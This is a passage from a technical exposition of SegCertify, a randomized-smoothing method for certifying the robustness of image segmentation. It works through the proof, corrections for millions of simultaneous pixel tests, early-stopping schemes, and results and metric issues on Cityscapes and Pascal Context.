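A p-value also measures the strength of the evidence without requiring a significance level to be fixed first. Fischer and colleagues cite this as an advantage of the test, because p-values are small unless the observed share is close to τ, and a correction such as Holm's can use the very small ones to relax the requirement on the rest. Methods exist for making many Clopper–Pearson bounds hold jointly, but they rely on repeated resampling, which Fischer and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for realistic segmentation.

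Both versions are slightly stricter than they need to be. A count out of 100 can take only 101 values, so the error rate jumps from 0.0004 at a cutoff of 89 to 0.00103 at 88, and no cutoff gives exactly 0.001. Voráček removes this excess strictness with a random draw. A pixel with a count of 88 would get the label about 96% of the time, and the type I error rate at p = τ would be exactly α. The result for a borderline pixel then depends partly on chance, but the guarantee stays valid.

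### Proposition 1 and its proof

Let Îₓ be the set of components that SegCertify labels, and Iₓ the set that the thresholded model labels. By Proposition 1, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise draws, Îₓ ⊆ Iₓ and every label SegCertify returns matches the thresholded model's label for that component.

The proof conditions on the outcome of the first batch. This fixes the guesses ĉᵢ and therefore the N null hypotheses pᵢ ≤ τ, where pᵢ is the probability of ĉᵢ at component i. The fresh runs are independent of the first batch, so each kᵢ is binomial with success probability pᵢ.

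If pᵢ ≤ τ, then for any level u, the p-value is at most u with probability at most u. This holds because a p-value of at most u means that the count reached some cutoff, and the probability of reaching that cutoff is highest at pᵢ = τ, where it is at most u by the definition of the p-value. For p-values with this property, the correction in step 6 keeps the probability of even one type I error at or below α.

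Now suppose that no type I error occurs. Then every returned class has pᵢ > τ. Since τ is at least one half, no other class can exceed τ at that component, so the thresholded model returns ĉᵢ there and i belongs to Iₓ. The bound α holds for each possible outcome of the first batch, so it also holds overall. ∎

The published proof considers only labels on components outside Iₓ. A wrong class on a component inside Iₓ would also break the proposition, but the correction covers this case too, because the wrong class has a probability below 1 − τ and assigning it is therefore a type I error.

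Together with the shift bound, this means that with probability at least 1 − α, every returned label is the majority class throughout the ball of radius R. As printed, the proposition gives the same guarantee for the thresholded model's output, which is too strong for the same reason as in Theorem 5.1.

### Abstentions and the scope of the guarantee

SegCertify returns ∅ at a component for one of three reasons:

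- The top-class probability is at or below τ, so the thresholded model abstains as well.
- The first batch suggested the wrong class.
- The guess was right, but the fresh runs did not give enough evidence to pass the corrected test.

More runs can fix the last two but not the first. The output does not show which reason applies, although a pixel with 95 agreeing runs is more likely to reflect a type II error than one with 60.

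Proposition 1 does not guarantee a minimum number of labels, so an algorithm that returned ∅ everywhere would satisfy it. Fischer and colleagues note that the rate of type II errors is hard to predict without detailed knowledge of the base model, so they measure it by experiment.

For each image, α bounds the probability of at least one type I error across all its labels. Over 100 images at α = 0.001, the chance that at least one image contains a type I error can be as high as about 10%. The guarantee also applies to the procedure before the noise is drawn, so it does not give a 99.9% probability that a particular finished label map is free of type I errors.

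Voráček points out that if too many pixels come back as ∅, one can't draw another 100 runs and test again, because the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability α. He instead proposes planning repeated checks from the start, for example after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on runs, at levels α/2, α/6, α/12, α/20 and so on, which add up to no more than α. For a single label, sampling can then stop as soon as the answer is clear. In segmentation, the pixels share their runs, so sampling would have to continue until the slowest pixel of interest was settled.

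A new input needs new samples, even if it lies inside the certified ball of an image that SegCertify has processed. For whole-image classification, Cohen and colleagues have a faster prediction procedure, PREDICT, which only tests whether the leading class really leads and does not compute a radius. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images using 100 runs per image and on 1% using 10,000. SegCertify has no separate prediction procedure, because prediction and certification both have to establish which components exceed τ. Fischer and colleagues suggest a larger α and a smaller n when speed matters more.

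Suppose SegCertify runs once on an image x and once on a perturbed image z within distance R of x, each time with failure probability α. With probability at least 1 − 2α, the two label maps agree at every pixel where both runs return a class.

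## Correcting for millions of simultaneous tests

SegCertify runs a separate binomial test on each of the N = 2,097,152 pixels of a Cityscapes image. If each test uses level α = 0.001, the expected number of type I errors can reach 0.001 × 2,097,152 ≈ 2,097.

That figure is a worst case. With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, the cutoff is 89 agreeing runs, which has a true error rate of 0.0004. The expected number of false certificates is therefore at most about 825, and only if every pixel sits exactly at τ. Pixels well below τ rarely reach the cutoff; at a top-class probability of 0.70, about six in a million do. But a small fraction of borderline pixels is enough to break the guarantee. If 1% of the pixels lie just below 0.75, we should expect about eight false certificates in the image. With independent errors, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 4,000.

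Statisticians know the problem from genetics, where one study may test thousands of genes at once. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives the example of 10,000 genes that all behave identically under two conditions. Testing each gene at level 0.1 yields about 1,000 false discoveries.

The usual remedy is to limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one type I error among all the tests. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, point out that which tests form a family depends on the situation. For SegCertify, the family consists of the tests on all the pixels of one image.

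### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to keep the FWER at or below α is to run each of the N tests at level α/N. Suppose m₀ of the pixels have a guessed class with probability at or below τ, so that a certificate there would be a type I error. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

FWER ≤ m₀ × α/N ≤ α.

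Roquain derives the same result from the expected number of type I errors, which is also at most m₀α/N. At α = 0.001, SegCertify therefore issues at most one false certificate per thousand images on average.

On a Cityscapes image, the corrected significance level is 0.001/2,097,152 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. At n = 100 and τ = 0.75, the correction raises the number of runs that must agree from 89 to 98. The p-value is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 98 agreeing runs and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ for 97.

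Many pixels that would pass a single test now fail. With a correct guess, the chance of getting a label is:

| True top-class probability | One test, n = 100 (89 needed) | Bonferroni, n = 100 (98 needed) | Bonferroni, n = 200 (185 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 99.6% | 12% | 96% |
| 0.99 | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% |

For a pixel at 0.95, doubling the number of runs nearly offsets the correction for two million tests. The p-value of a stable pixel shrinks exponentially with the number of runs n, so the runs needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of tests N.

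### Holm's step-down procedure

Bonferroni's correction divides α by N even when most pixels are far above τ and can't produce a type I error at all. If we knew m₀, we could test at α/m₀ instead. Holm's procedure, from 1979, gets part of this gain without knowing m₀:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), the one after that with α/(N − 2), and so on.
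3. Stop at the first p-value above its level. Label all the pixels before it and abstain on that pixel and all later ones.

Take five pixels with α = 0.001, n = 100 and τ = 0.75:

| Agreeing runs | p-value | Bonferroni's level | Holm's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 95 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |
| 90 | 0.00014 | 0.0002 | 0.00033 |
| 89 | 0.00039 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
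| 80 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

Bonferroni's correction labels the first three pixels, and Holm's procedure labels the first four. Under Holm's procedure, whether the pixel with 89 agreeing runs passes depends on the other pixels' counts. If the third pixel had 85 agreeing runs instead of 90, the pixel with 89 would rank third, be tested at a level of 0.00033, and fail.

To see why Holm's procedure keeps the FWER at or below α, suppose it makes a type I error, and let j be the position of the first one in the sorted order. The j − 1 pixels before it are all truly above τ, and there are only N − m₀ such pixels, so j − 1 ≤ N − m₀. The level at position j, α/(N − j + 1), is therefore at most α/m₀. So a type I error can occur only if at least one of the m₀ pixels at or below τ has a p-value of α/m₀ or less. By the union bound, this has probability at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

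In segmentation, nearly all the p-values are tied, because a count out of 100 can produce only 101 different p-values. Lehmann and Romano show that the order within a tie doesn't matter. Because the levels only rise, if one pixel in a tied group passes, the whole group passes. Holm's procedure therefore goes down the list of counts and checks at each one whether enough pixels have already passed. On a Cityscapes image, pixels with 97 agreeing runs get their labels only if about 77% of all pixels have already passed with 98 or more. The required share rises to 97% for pixels with 96 agreeing runs and 99.6% for those with 95.

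This explains why the gain on real images is small. If about 93% of the pixels get a label, Holm's procedure lowers the requirement only from 98 runs to 97, so it gains only the pixels with a count of exactly 97. In the image experiments of Fischer and colleagues, Holm's procedure mostly reduced abstention by 0.3 percentage points or less compared with Bonferroni's correction. The gain was 1.7 points in their multi-scale setting, where the network labels the image at several sizes and combines the results. In one comparison Bonferroni's correction did better. Separate noise draws for the two procedures would explain this, since on the same counts Holm's labels every pixel that Bonferroni's does.

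### When full agreement is not enough

Holm's first step compares the smallest p-value with α/N, exactly as Bonferroni's correction does. The smallest possible p-value is τⁿ, so under either procedure SegCertify abstains on the whole image unless

τⁿ ≤ α/N.

At α = 0.001 this gives the following minimum numbers of runs:

| Input | N | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 25 | 135 | 688 |
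| ShapeNet point cloud | 2,048 | 51 | 284 | 1,446 |
| Pascal Context image | 230,400 | 67 | 376 | 1,916 |
| Cityscapes image | 2,097,152 | 75 | 419 | 2,136 |

Going from one label to two million triples the minimum number of samples. Massena and colleagues summarise Fischer and colleagues as finding that naively smoothing every pixel requires too many samples. That is true if every pixel must be certified, but the correction is only a small part of the reason. The pixels that need the most samples are those whose top-class probability is barely above the threshold, and they would need many even in a single test.

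The minimum also explains a sudden collapse that Fischer and colleagues observed. With n = 300, certified accuracy fell gradually as they raised τ, and then dropped sharply beyond τ = 0.92. For a full Cityscapes image the highest usable threshold at n = 300 is (α/N)^(1/300) ≈ 0.931. An image with a sixteenth as many pixels would move this only to about 0.94. Near the limit, the test requires almost perfect agreement:

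| τ | Agreeing runs needed out of 300 | Chance of a label at probability 0.99 | At probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 297 | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 0.92 | 299 | 20% | 96% |
| 0.93 | 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 0.94 | impossible | 0% | 0% |

So the collapse comes from using too few samples. The network's predictions are just as stable at τ = 0.94 as at 0.92, and more runs would restore most of the labels.

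The same effect appears with a single label. According to Voráček, many published robustness curves drop sharply at the end because the estimated probability cannot exceed α^(1/n). His randomised test softens the drop for one label but does little for segmentation. With Bonferroni's correction and n = 300, the test would label about 5% of the pixels whose samples all agree if τ = 0.94, and 0.2% of them if τ = 0.95.

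If a single failure probability of 0.001 has to cover a thousand Cityscapes images together, the level per pixel is 4.8 × 10⁻¹³. The minimum at τ = 0.75 then rises to 99 runs, and with n = 100 a pixel passes Bonferroni's correction only if all 100 runs agree.

### Pixels that share the same noise

If the noise in one copy blurs a car, hundreds of neighbouring pixels may change class together, so their counts are dependent.

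Both procedures stay valid when the tests are dependent, because the union bound makes no assumption about how the events relate to each other and the proof of Holm's procedure relies only on that bound. Dependence can, however, make the corrections stricter than necessary. In the extreme case where all the pixels pass or fail together, Bonferroni's correction holds the FWER at α/N, two million times lower than required.

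Šidák's correction is exact when the tests are independent. It uses the level

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N),

which comes from setting the probability that all N tests avoid an error, (1 − level)ᴺ, equal to 1 − α. Independence clearly fails for pixels that share their noise. Šidák's level does remain valid under some kinds of positive dependence, but someone would have to establish that for the network in question. The reward would be tiny, because at α = 0.001 Šidák's level is only 0.05% higher than Bonferroni's. The cutoff for a Cityscapes image remains 98.

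Resampling methods estimate the dependence between tests from the data. They redraw from the observed runs many times to see how small the smallest p-value tends to be when errors occur together. Fischer and colleagues rule these methods out as too computationally demanding. SegCertify needs to keep only one set of class counts per pixel, whereas a resampling method would have to keep every label from every run, about 210 million labels at n = 100, and go through them again for each of thousands of redraws.

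Even accounting perfectly for the dependence between pixels would lower the required agreement by only a few runs. If two million dependent pixels behaved like 2,097 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 1,000, the required agreement would fall from 98 runs to 95, and the minimum n at τ = 0.75 would fall from 75 to 51.

Without assumptions about how the p-values depend on each other, none of Holm's levels can be raised without losing the guarantee. Lehmann and Romano prove that if any one of them is raised, some joint distribution of the p-values gives an FWER above α.

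### Tolerating some false certificates

One false certificate among two million may be acceptable, and some error rates permit a few. The k-FWER is the probability of k or more type I errors, so the ordinary FWER is the case k = 1. Lehmann and Romano show that testing every hypothesis at level kα/N keeps the k-FWER at or below α. The expected number of type I errors is then at most kα, so by Markov's inequality the probability of k or more is at most α. This guarantee also holds under any dependence between the tests. Lehmann and Romano also give a step-down version that improves on this procedure in the way Holm's improves on Bonferroni's.

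In an appendix, Fischer and colleagues experiment with k-FWER control as an error budget, which allows a small share of the components to be falsely certified. If the budget is a fixed share b of the N pixels, k is bN and the level becomes bα, which doesn't depend on N. A budget of 1% gives a level of 10⁻⁵. At that level, 93 runs must agree when n = 100, and the minimum n at τ = 0.75 is 41.

However, 1% of a Cityscapes image is nearly 21,000 pixels, enough to cover a region 100 pixels wide and 209 high, about the shape of a pedestrian close to the car. The budget limits how many certificates are false but not where they are, and because the pixels share their noise, the false ones may well lie next to each other. Where small objects matter, I would want a much smaller budget. A budget of 0.01%, or about 210 pixels, requires 96 agreeing runs, only two fewer than Bonferroni's correction.

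An alternative is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected value of the false discovery proportion, which is the number of type I errors divided by the number of labels returned (or zero if no labels are returned). The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/N, and labels the k pixels with the smallest p-values. When most pixels are stable, k is close to N, so the threshold αk/N is close to α and there is hardly any correction.

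For a Cityscapes image in which 93% of the pixels get a label, with α = 0.001, n = 100 and τ = 0.75, the options compare as follows:

| What the procedure limits | Level per pixel | Agreeing runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each test separately | 0.001 | 89 |
| FWER, Bonferroni | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 98 |
| FWER, Holm | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 97 |
| k-FWER, budget of 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 93 |
| FDR, Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.00093 | 89 |
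| FDR, valid under any dependence | 0.00006 | 91 |

Fischer and colleagues consider FDR control a weaker guarantee because it limits an expectation rather than the probability of an error on a given image. They describe the FDR as the expected number of errors, but the standard definition uses the expected proportion. Limiting the expected number to 0.001 would be at least as strict as limiting the FWER to 0.001, whereas limiting the expected proportion to 0.001 permits an average of about 1,950 false certificates in an image with 1.95 million labels.

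The proportion of false labels can also vary widely around its average. An FDR of 0.001 could mean that 0.1% of the labels are false every time the procedure is used, or that none are false 999 times out of 1,000 and all are false the other time. Lehmann and Romano derive a crude limit. If the FDR is at most q, the proportion of false labels exceeds γ with probability at most q/γ, so with q = 0.001 there could still be a 10% chance that more than 1% of the labels are false. They therefore propose limiting that probability directly. Their procedure is also step-down and its first level is again α/N, so it needs at least as many runs as Bonferroni's correction before it can label anything.

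FDR control also depends on how the tests are related. Roquain proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence, in which a larger p-value at one pixel makes larger p-values elsewhere more likely. Segmentation can violate this, for example at two pixels on opposite sides of the edge between road and sidewalk. Noise that moves the predicted edge to the left mislabels one of them, and noise that moves it to the right mislabels the other, so the two are rarely wrong in the same run. Another version of the procedure needs no assumption about dependence, but it divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 15 for a Cityscapes image. The last row of the table uses this version.

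Later work on smoothed segmentation has kept the stricter standard. Anani and colleagues' method, which replaces some abstentions with coarser classes, still limits the probability of making even one type I error across all N pixels.

### Stopping early

SegCertify fixes n in advance, although a stable pixel's class may be clear after 80 runs and a borderline pixel's may still be unclear after 1,000. Several methods for certifying single labels decide when to stop as they sample. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) sample in stages. After each stage, they certify the target radius, give up, or continue with a much larger batch. Each stage is another test, so they divide α by the number of stages.

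The planned repeated checks of Voráček are one kind of confidence sequence, a rule that gives an interval after every sample such that, with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true probability at once. He compared two kinds with the staged method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, counting the average number of samples needed to decide whether an input is robust at a given radius:

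| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sampling | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence from repeated intervals | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Confidence sequence from betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The usual fixed design takes 100,000 samples for every input.

In the betting version, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each run will return the guessed class, at odds that would be fair if the class had probability τ. If the odds are fair, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the class comes up in more than a fraction τ of runs and the wealth reaches 1/α, we can conclude that the true probability is above τ. The gambler stakes money in proportion to the frequencies so far, so the wealth grows faster the further the true probability is from τ.

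More recent work also deals with one label at a time. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to the margin between the top class's score and the runner-up's. *RRISE* (2026) mentions methods that use fewer samples for easy inputs and more for ambiguous ones. It argues that these methods and early stopping reduce the average computation but still require noisy runs for each new input.

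The statistics extend easily to many pixels. With Bonferroni's correction, each pixel gets its own imaginary gambler, whose wealth has to reach N/α, about 2.1 billion, instead of 1/α. The union bound then covers all the pixels and stopping times together. On a pixel where all runs agree, the wealth after n runs is about τ⁻ⁿ/√(πn), so at τ = 0.75 the pixel passes after 85 runs, compared with 75 in the fixed test. Staged sampling raises the minimum even less, from 75 to 80 runs with four stages.

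Saving runs is harder, because all the pixels share them. At τ = 0.75, the betting test on a Cityscapes image would take roughly this many runs to label a pixel:

| True top-class probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 170 |
| 0.85 | 850 |
| 0.80 | 3,700 |
| 0.76 | 100,000 |

An image with two million pixels will nearly always contain some close to 0.75, so waiting until every pixel is settled is impractical. But since the intervals hold at all times simultaneously, the decision to stop can depend on the whole label map. One could stop once 95% of the pixels have labels, or once the last hundred runs have added almost no new labels, and abstain on the rest. A stable image would then need little more than 100 runs, and sampling could continue on a difficult one without breaking the guarantee.

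## Results on Cityscapes and Pascal Context

Fischer and colleagues ran SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes and 100 from Pascal Context. These were the first certification results for segmentation at this scale. Their base model was HRNetV2, a convolutional network with about 66 million parameters. They trained it on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, a quarter of the range of a colour value, and certified with n₀ = 10 and α = 0.001.

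### What noise training costs and what certification costs

On full-size Cityscapes images, with n = 100, τ = 0.75 and therefore R = 0.17, the scores are:

| Model | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no certificate | 0.97 | 0.81 | none |
| Noise-trained network, no certificate | 0.91 | 0.57 | none |
| SegCertify on the noise-trained network | 0.88 | 0.59 | 11% |

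Certified accuracy is nine points below the accuracy of an ordinary network. Training on noise accounts for six of those points, raising the error rate from 3% to 9%. It also lowers mIoU by 0.24, and certification then raises mIoU by 0.02.

This is why much of the later work is on improving the base model, for example by putting a separate denoiser in front of an ordinary network. A better statistical test could recover at most a few points of accuracy here.

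Certification also changes what happens to the errors. The noise-trained network mislabels 9% of pixels. SegCertify fails to label 12% correctly, but it abstains on nearly all of them, so only about 1% of pixels carry a certified wrong label. (This assumes that accuracy and abstention are shares of the same set of pixels, which the published figures support but do not settle.)

### Noise level and threshold

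Anani and colleagues re-ran SegCertify with the same network weights on the first 200 images of each dataset. The last column in the tables below gives the percentage of pixels certified for the wrong class, calculated by subtracting accuracy and abstention from 100%.

On Cityscapes they found:

| σ | τ | R | Certified accuracy | mIoU | Abstention | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
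| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 14% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 26% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 22% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 39% | 25% |

The rows with τ = 0.95 use n = 500, since 100 runs could not certify anything at that threshold.

Raising τ from 0.75 to 0.95 at σ = 0.25 lowers accuracy by only three points. It also halves the share of certified wrong labels, because a wrong label has to be very stable to pass the higher threshold. Raising σ hurts performance far more. At σ = 0.5, the network receives twice the noise it was trained on, and its mIoU of 0.05 means it no longer recognises most classes.

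Abstention rises only to 26% for a network in that state. On a third of the pixels, the network predicts the same wrong class on almost every noisy copy, so SegCertify certifies that class. The abstention rate is therefore a poor indicator of whether σ is too high for the network.

Anani and colleagues tested the same Cityscapes network on ACDC, a set of traffic scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness, which differ from its training data. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, abstention tripled to 21%, and about 12% of pixels received a certified wrong label. The added abstentions therefore caught only part of the extra errors.

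### Shrinking the image

Fischer and colleagues raised certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 0.34 at full scale to 0.86 by shrinking each noisy image to half its width and height before passing it to the network.

Shrinking an image reduces noise because it averages neighbouring pixels. If each pixel of the small image is the mean of a 2 × 2 block, and the noise in the four pixels is independent, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √4 = 2, from 0.5 to 0.25, which is the level in the training images. The scene mostly survives the averaging because neighbouring pixels tend to show the same object.

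Resizing the image does not weaken the certificate, because shrinking the image, running the network and enlarging the label map are all part of the base model f, and the theorem allows any f. The noise is added to the full-size image, so the radius R = 0.34 applies to perturbations of the full-size image.

The averaging also shrinks the attacker's perturbation. The square of a mean of four numbers is at most a quarter of the sum of their squares. Summing over all blocks shows that a perturbation of length ‖δ‖₂ in the large image has length at most ‖δ‖₂/2 in the small one. Certifying R = 0.34 with σ = 0.5 at full size thus amounts to certifying R = 0.17 with σ = 0.25 on the small image. The network can do that because it only receives noise of the kind it was trained on.

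Shrinking the image removes detail. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide is only 10 pixels wide at half scale and 5 at quarter scale. Accuracy over all pixels is barely affected by this loss, so it is a poor guide to how far to shrink the image.

The 0.34 at full scale for σ = 0.5 could also be improved. All these experiments use a network trained at σ = 0.25. Training a second one at σ = 0.5 would remove the mismatch, though it would presumably lower the accuracy on clean images further.

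### Pascal Context

Pascal Context results are much weaker at every setting. In the re-run by Anani and colleagues they were:

| σ | τ | R | Certified accuracy | mIoU | Abstention | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 20% | 23% |
| 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 41% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 30% | 17% |
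| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 46% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 59% | 29% |

Results are worse on Pascal Context than on Cityscapes because the base model is much worse. Before any certification, the noise-trained network labels 58% of pixels correctly, with an mIoU of 0.15. Certification at R = 0.17 lowers accuracy by one point. The correction for multiple tests does not explain the gap, since it is slightly milder for Pascal Context's smaller images, where a pixel needs 97 agreeing runs out of 100 instead of the 98 needed on Cityscapes.

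Pascal Context is harder to segment than Cityscapes, partly because it has 59 foreground classes instead of 19, and some of them are difficult to tell apart even in a clear photograph. Anani and colleagues looked at which classes alternate on abstained pixels, and the common sets included {floor, ground} and {grass, mountain, sky}. The street scenes in Cityscapes also resemble each other, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so a network can guess a lot from position alone. Position is less informative in Pascal Context.

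At R = 0.17 on Pascal Context, about 29% of the pixels that get a label are labeled incorrectly (23 out of 80), compared with about 4% on Cityscapes. The certificate and its failure probability are the same for both datasets.

### Where the model abstains

In the Cityscapes images, Fischer and colleagues observed abstentions mainly along class boundaries, in areas that the network predicts wrongly, and on objects of unused classes, which are not among the 19 classes the network can return. The network has no correct class to choose for these objects, so noise easily changes its prediction.

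Noise moves predicted edges slightly in each run. If an edge's position varies with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, a pixel 1.4 pixels from the average edge keeps its class in 75% of runs, so the ideal thresholded model abstains only on a strip about 3 pixels wide. But SegCertify with n = 100 needs 98 runs to agree, and a pixel must be about 4 pixels from the average edge to have an even chance of that. SegCertify therefore abstains on a strip about 8 pixels wide, and most of these abstentions are type II errors, which more runs would reduce.

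Anani and colleagues measured how often SegCertify abstains near boundaries on 100 Cityscapes images, counting as boundary pixels those in a narrow band along each change of label in the ground truth. SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels, 5.1% of other pixels, and 7.3% of pixels overall. These rates imply that about 15% of all pixels lie in the band and that they account for roughly 40% of the abstentions. Abstention is therefore most likely near boundaries, but more than half of the abstained pixels lie elsewhere.

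On Pascal Context, the abstention rates were 26.8% at boundaries and 20.0% elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, boundaries account for only about a tenth of the abstentions. The network's predictions are uncertain across whole regions, such as a floor that it sometimes labels as ground, so sharper edges would not reduce abstentions much.

Accuracy is also lower at boundaries. On Cityscapes, certified accuracy was 0.71 in the band and 0.92 outside it, and about 10% of boundary pixels had a certified wrong label, compared with 3% of other pixels. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the ground truth, since annotators do not draw edges in exactly the same place.

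Fischer and colleagues illustrate SegCertify with a street scene. They show the label map of the network without smoothing on an attacked version of the scene, where it mislabels large parts of the image, beside SegCertify's map of the clean scene, which only has some white areas where it abstains. Because the two pictures differ in both the method and the input, they do not measure how much smoothing helps against this attack. A direct comparison would also run SegCertify on the attacked image, where it might well abstain on more pixels.

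### What the scores count

Certified accuracy is the share of all pixels that are certified and correct, so an abstention counts as an error. A published accuracy could instead be the share of correct pixels among only those the method labels, in which case abstentions don't lower it. For the Cityscapes result of 0.88 with 11% abstention, 88% of all pixels are certified and correct under the first definition, and 78% under the second.

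The figures support the first reading. Under the second, which measures accuracy only among labelled pixels, accuracy and abstention would often add up to more than 1. For example, a model that abstains on 11% of pixels and is right on 99% of the rest would report 0.99 and 0.11. All the pairs in the tables above add up to less than 1, and one full-scale experiment with n = 300 gives exactly 1, with an accuracy of 0.86 and an abstention rate of 0.14. Anani and colleagues give the first reading as a formula that divides the number of correctly certified pixels by N. Their reported accuracy also falls as τ rises, whereas accuracy among labelled pixels alone should rise, because a higher threshold keeps the most stable pixels.

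No label is right for pixels of unused classes, so an accuracy of 0.97 for the ordinary network makes sense only if the evaluation leaves most of them out. If the abstention rate includes them, it covers a slightly different set of pixels than the accuracy does. That would help explain why the abstention rate was 11% in the original experiment and 7% in the re-run at nearly the same accuracy, although the two also used different numbers of images.

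The mIoU raises a further question, since certification appears to improve it from 0.57 to 0.59. Suppose that an image contains 100 pedestrian pixels. The network labels 80 of them correctly and also labels 40 road pixels as pedestrian, so its IoU for that class is

80 / (80 + 40 + 20) ≈ 0.57.

Now let the model abstain on 30 of the 40 false pedestrian pixels and on 10 of the 80 correct ones. If an abstention counts as a missed pixel of the true class, the IoU becomes

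70 / (70 + 10 + 30) ≈ 0.64.

The model finds fewer pedestrian pixels than before but gets a higher score because an abstention never counts as a false positive. Smoothing may also improve the predictions themselves, since a majority vote over 100 noisy copies can correct errors that a single run would make.

Absolute mIoU values are hard to compare between papers. With the same weights and settings, Fischer and colleagues report 0.59 for the certified model and Anani and colleagues report 0.37. For the uncertified noise-trained network, the values are 0.57 and 0.39. Pixel accuracy differs by only a point in both cases, so the gap most likely comes from how each group averages IoU. The treatment of classes that don't occur in an image matters a great deal. If a score of 0.59 is an average over the 12 classes present, counting the other 7 as zero lowers it to 0.37.

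### Small and rare objects

A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers 1,000 of the image's two million pixels. If SegCertify abstains on the whole figure, or certifies it as road, certified accuracy changes by 0.05 percentage points. Every pixel in the figure is also within 10 pixels of its outline, and abstentions and errors are most common near boundaries.

Averaging over classes instead of pixels gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. In the Cityscapes re-run at R = 0.17, this lowers Anani and colleagues' certified accuracy from 0.89 to 0.65 and raises abstention from 7% to 21%. At σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95, abstention is 31% averaged over classes and 12% averaged over pixels. Road, buildings and sky account for most of the good per-pixel result.

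The uncertified network has a class average of 0.47, well below the certified 0.65, even though its per-pixel accuracy is slightly higher. A majority vote could help rare classes somewhat, but hardly this much, so the two averages may have been calculated with different rules for absent classes. It is safer to compare the per-pixel and class-average figures within the certified results.

A different kind of certificate shows the same weakness more clearly. For their network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change, Massena and colleagues guarantee 81.8% pixel accuracy on Cityscapes against any perturbation of length 0.1, but the IoU they can guarantee for the class "person" at that length is only 3.8%, down from 47.4% without an attack. The bound is pessimistic, since it lets the attacker change the network's outputs in ways that perhaps no actual image could produce.

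For SegCertify, one could report a similar figure directly by counting how many pedestrians in the test images have, say, at least half of their pixels certified as "person". Neither accuracy nor mIoU measures this.

### Run time

Certifying one full-size Cityscapes image with n = 100 took Fischer and colleagues about 93 seconds, or more than two and a half hours for the 100 images of a single setting. The time for each image goes into 110 network runs and the statistical tests on two million pixels.

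Massena and colleagues timed SegCertify on images of 1024 × 1024 pixels with a newer graphics card. With σ = 0.2, it needed 62.1 seconds per image for 80 network runs and 63.3 seconds for 120. The forty extra runs added only 1.2 seconds, so nearly all of the minute must go into work that does not depend on the number of runs. They attribute part of the time to computing the p-values, which takes longer for larger images.

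Most of that work is avoidable. With τ and n fixed, a p-value depends only on the number of agreeing runs, and n = 100 allows only 101 possible counts. A program can compute the 101 p-values once and look up the right one for each pixel. Going by the timings above, an image would take a few seconds on the same hardware. This also affects any speed comparison that uses the slower figure.

Even a few seconds is too slow for a car that has to react to each camera frame. Certification also takes longer at τ = 0.95, where n = 500 requires 510 network runs per image, nearly five times as many as at τ = 0.75.

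### SegCertify as a baseline in later work

Recent papers still measure themselves against SegCertify, though not always under conditions that suit it. Massena and colleagues compared it with their own method in December 2025. They used DeepLabV3, another convolutional segmentation network, trained it at a noise level close to the one used for certification, and counted every abstention as an error. For each radius they chose the best of six noise levels between 0.15 and 0.5. Their results for SegCertify, as means over five repetitions, were:

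| Radius | Network runs | Best σ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.3 | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.2 | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | 60 | 0.4 | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | 120 | 0.2 | 84.8% |

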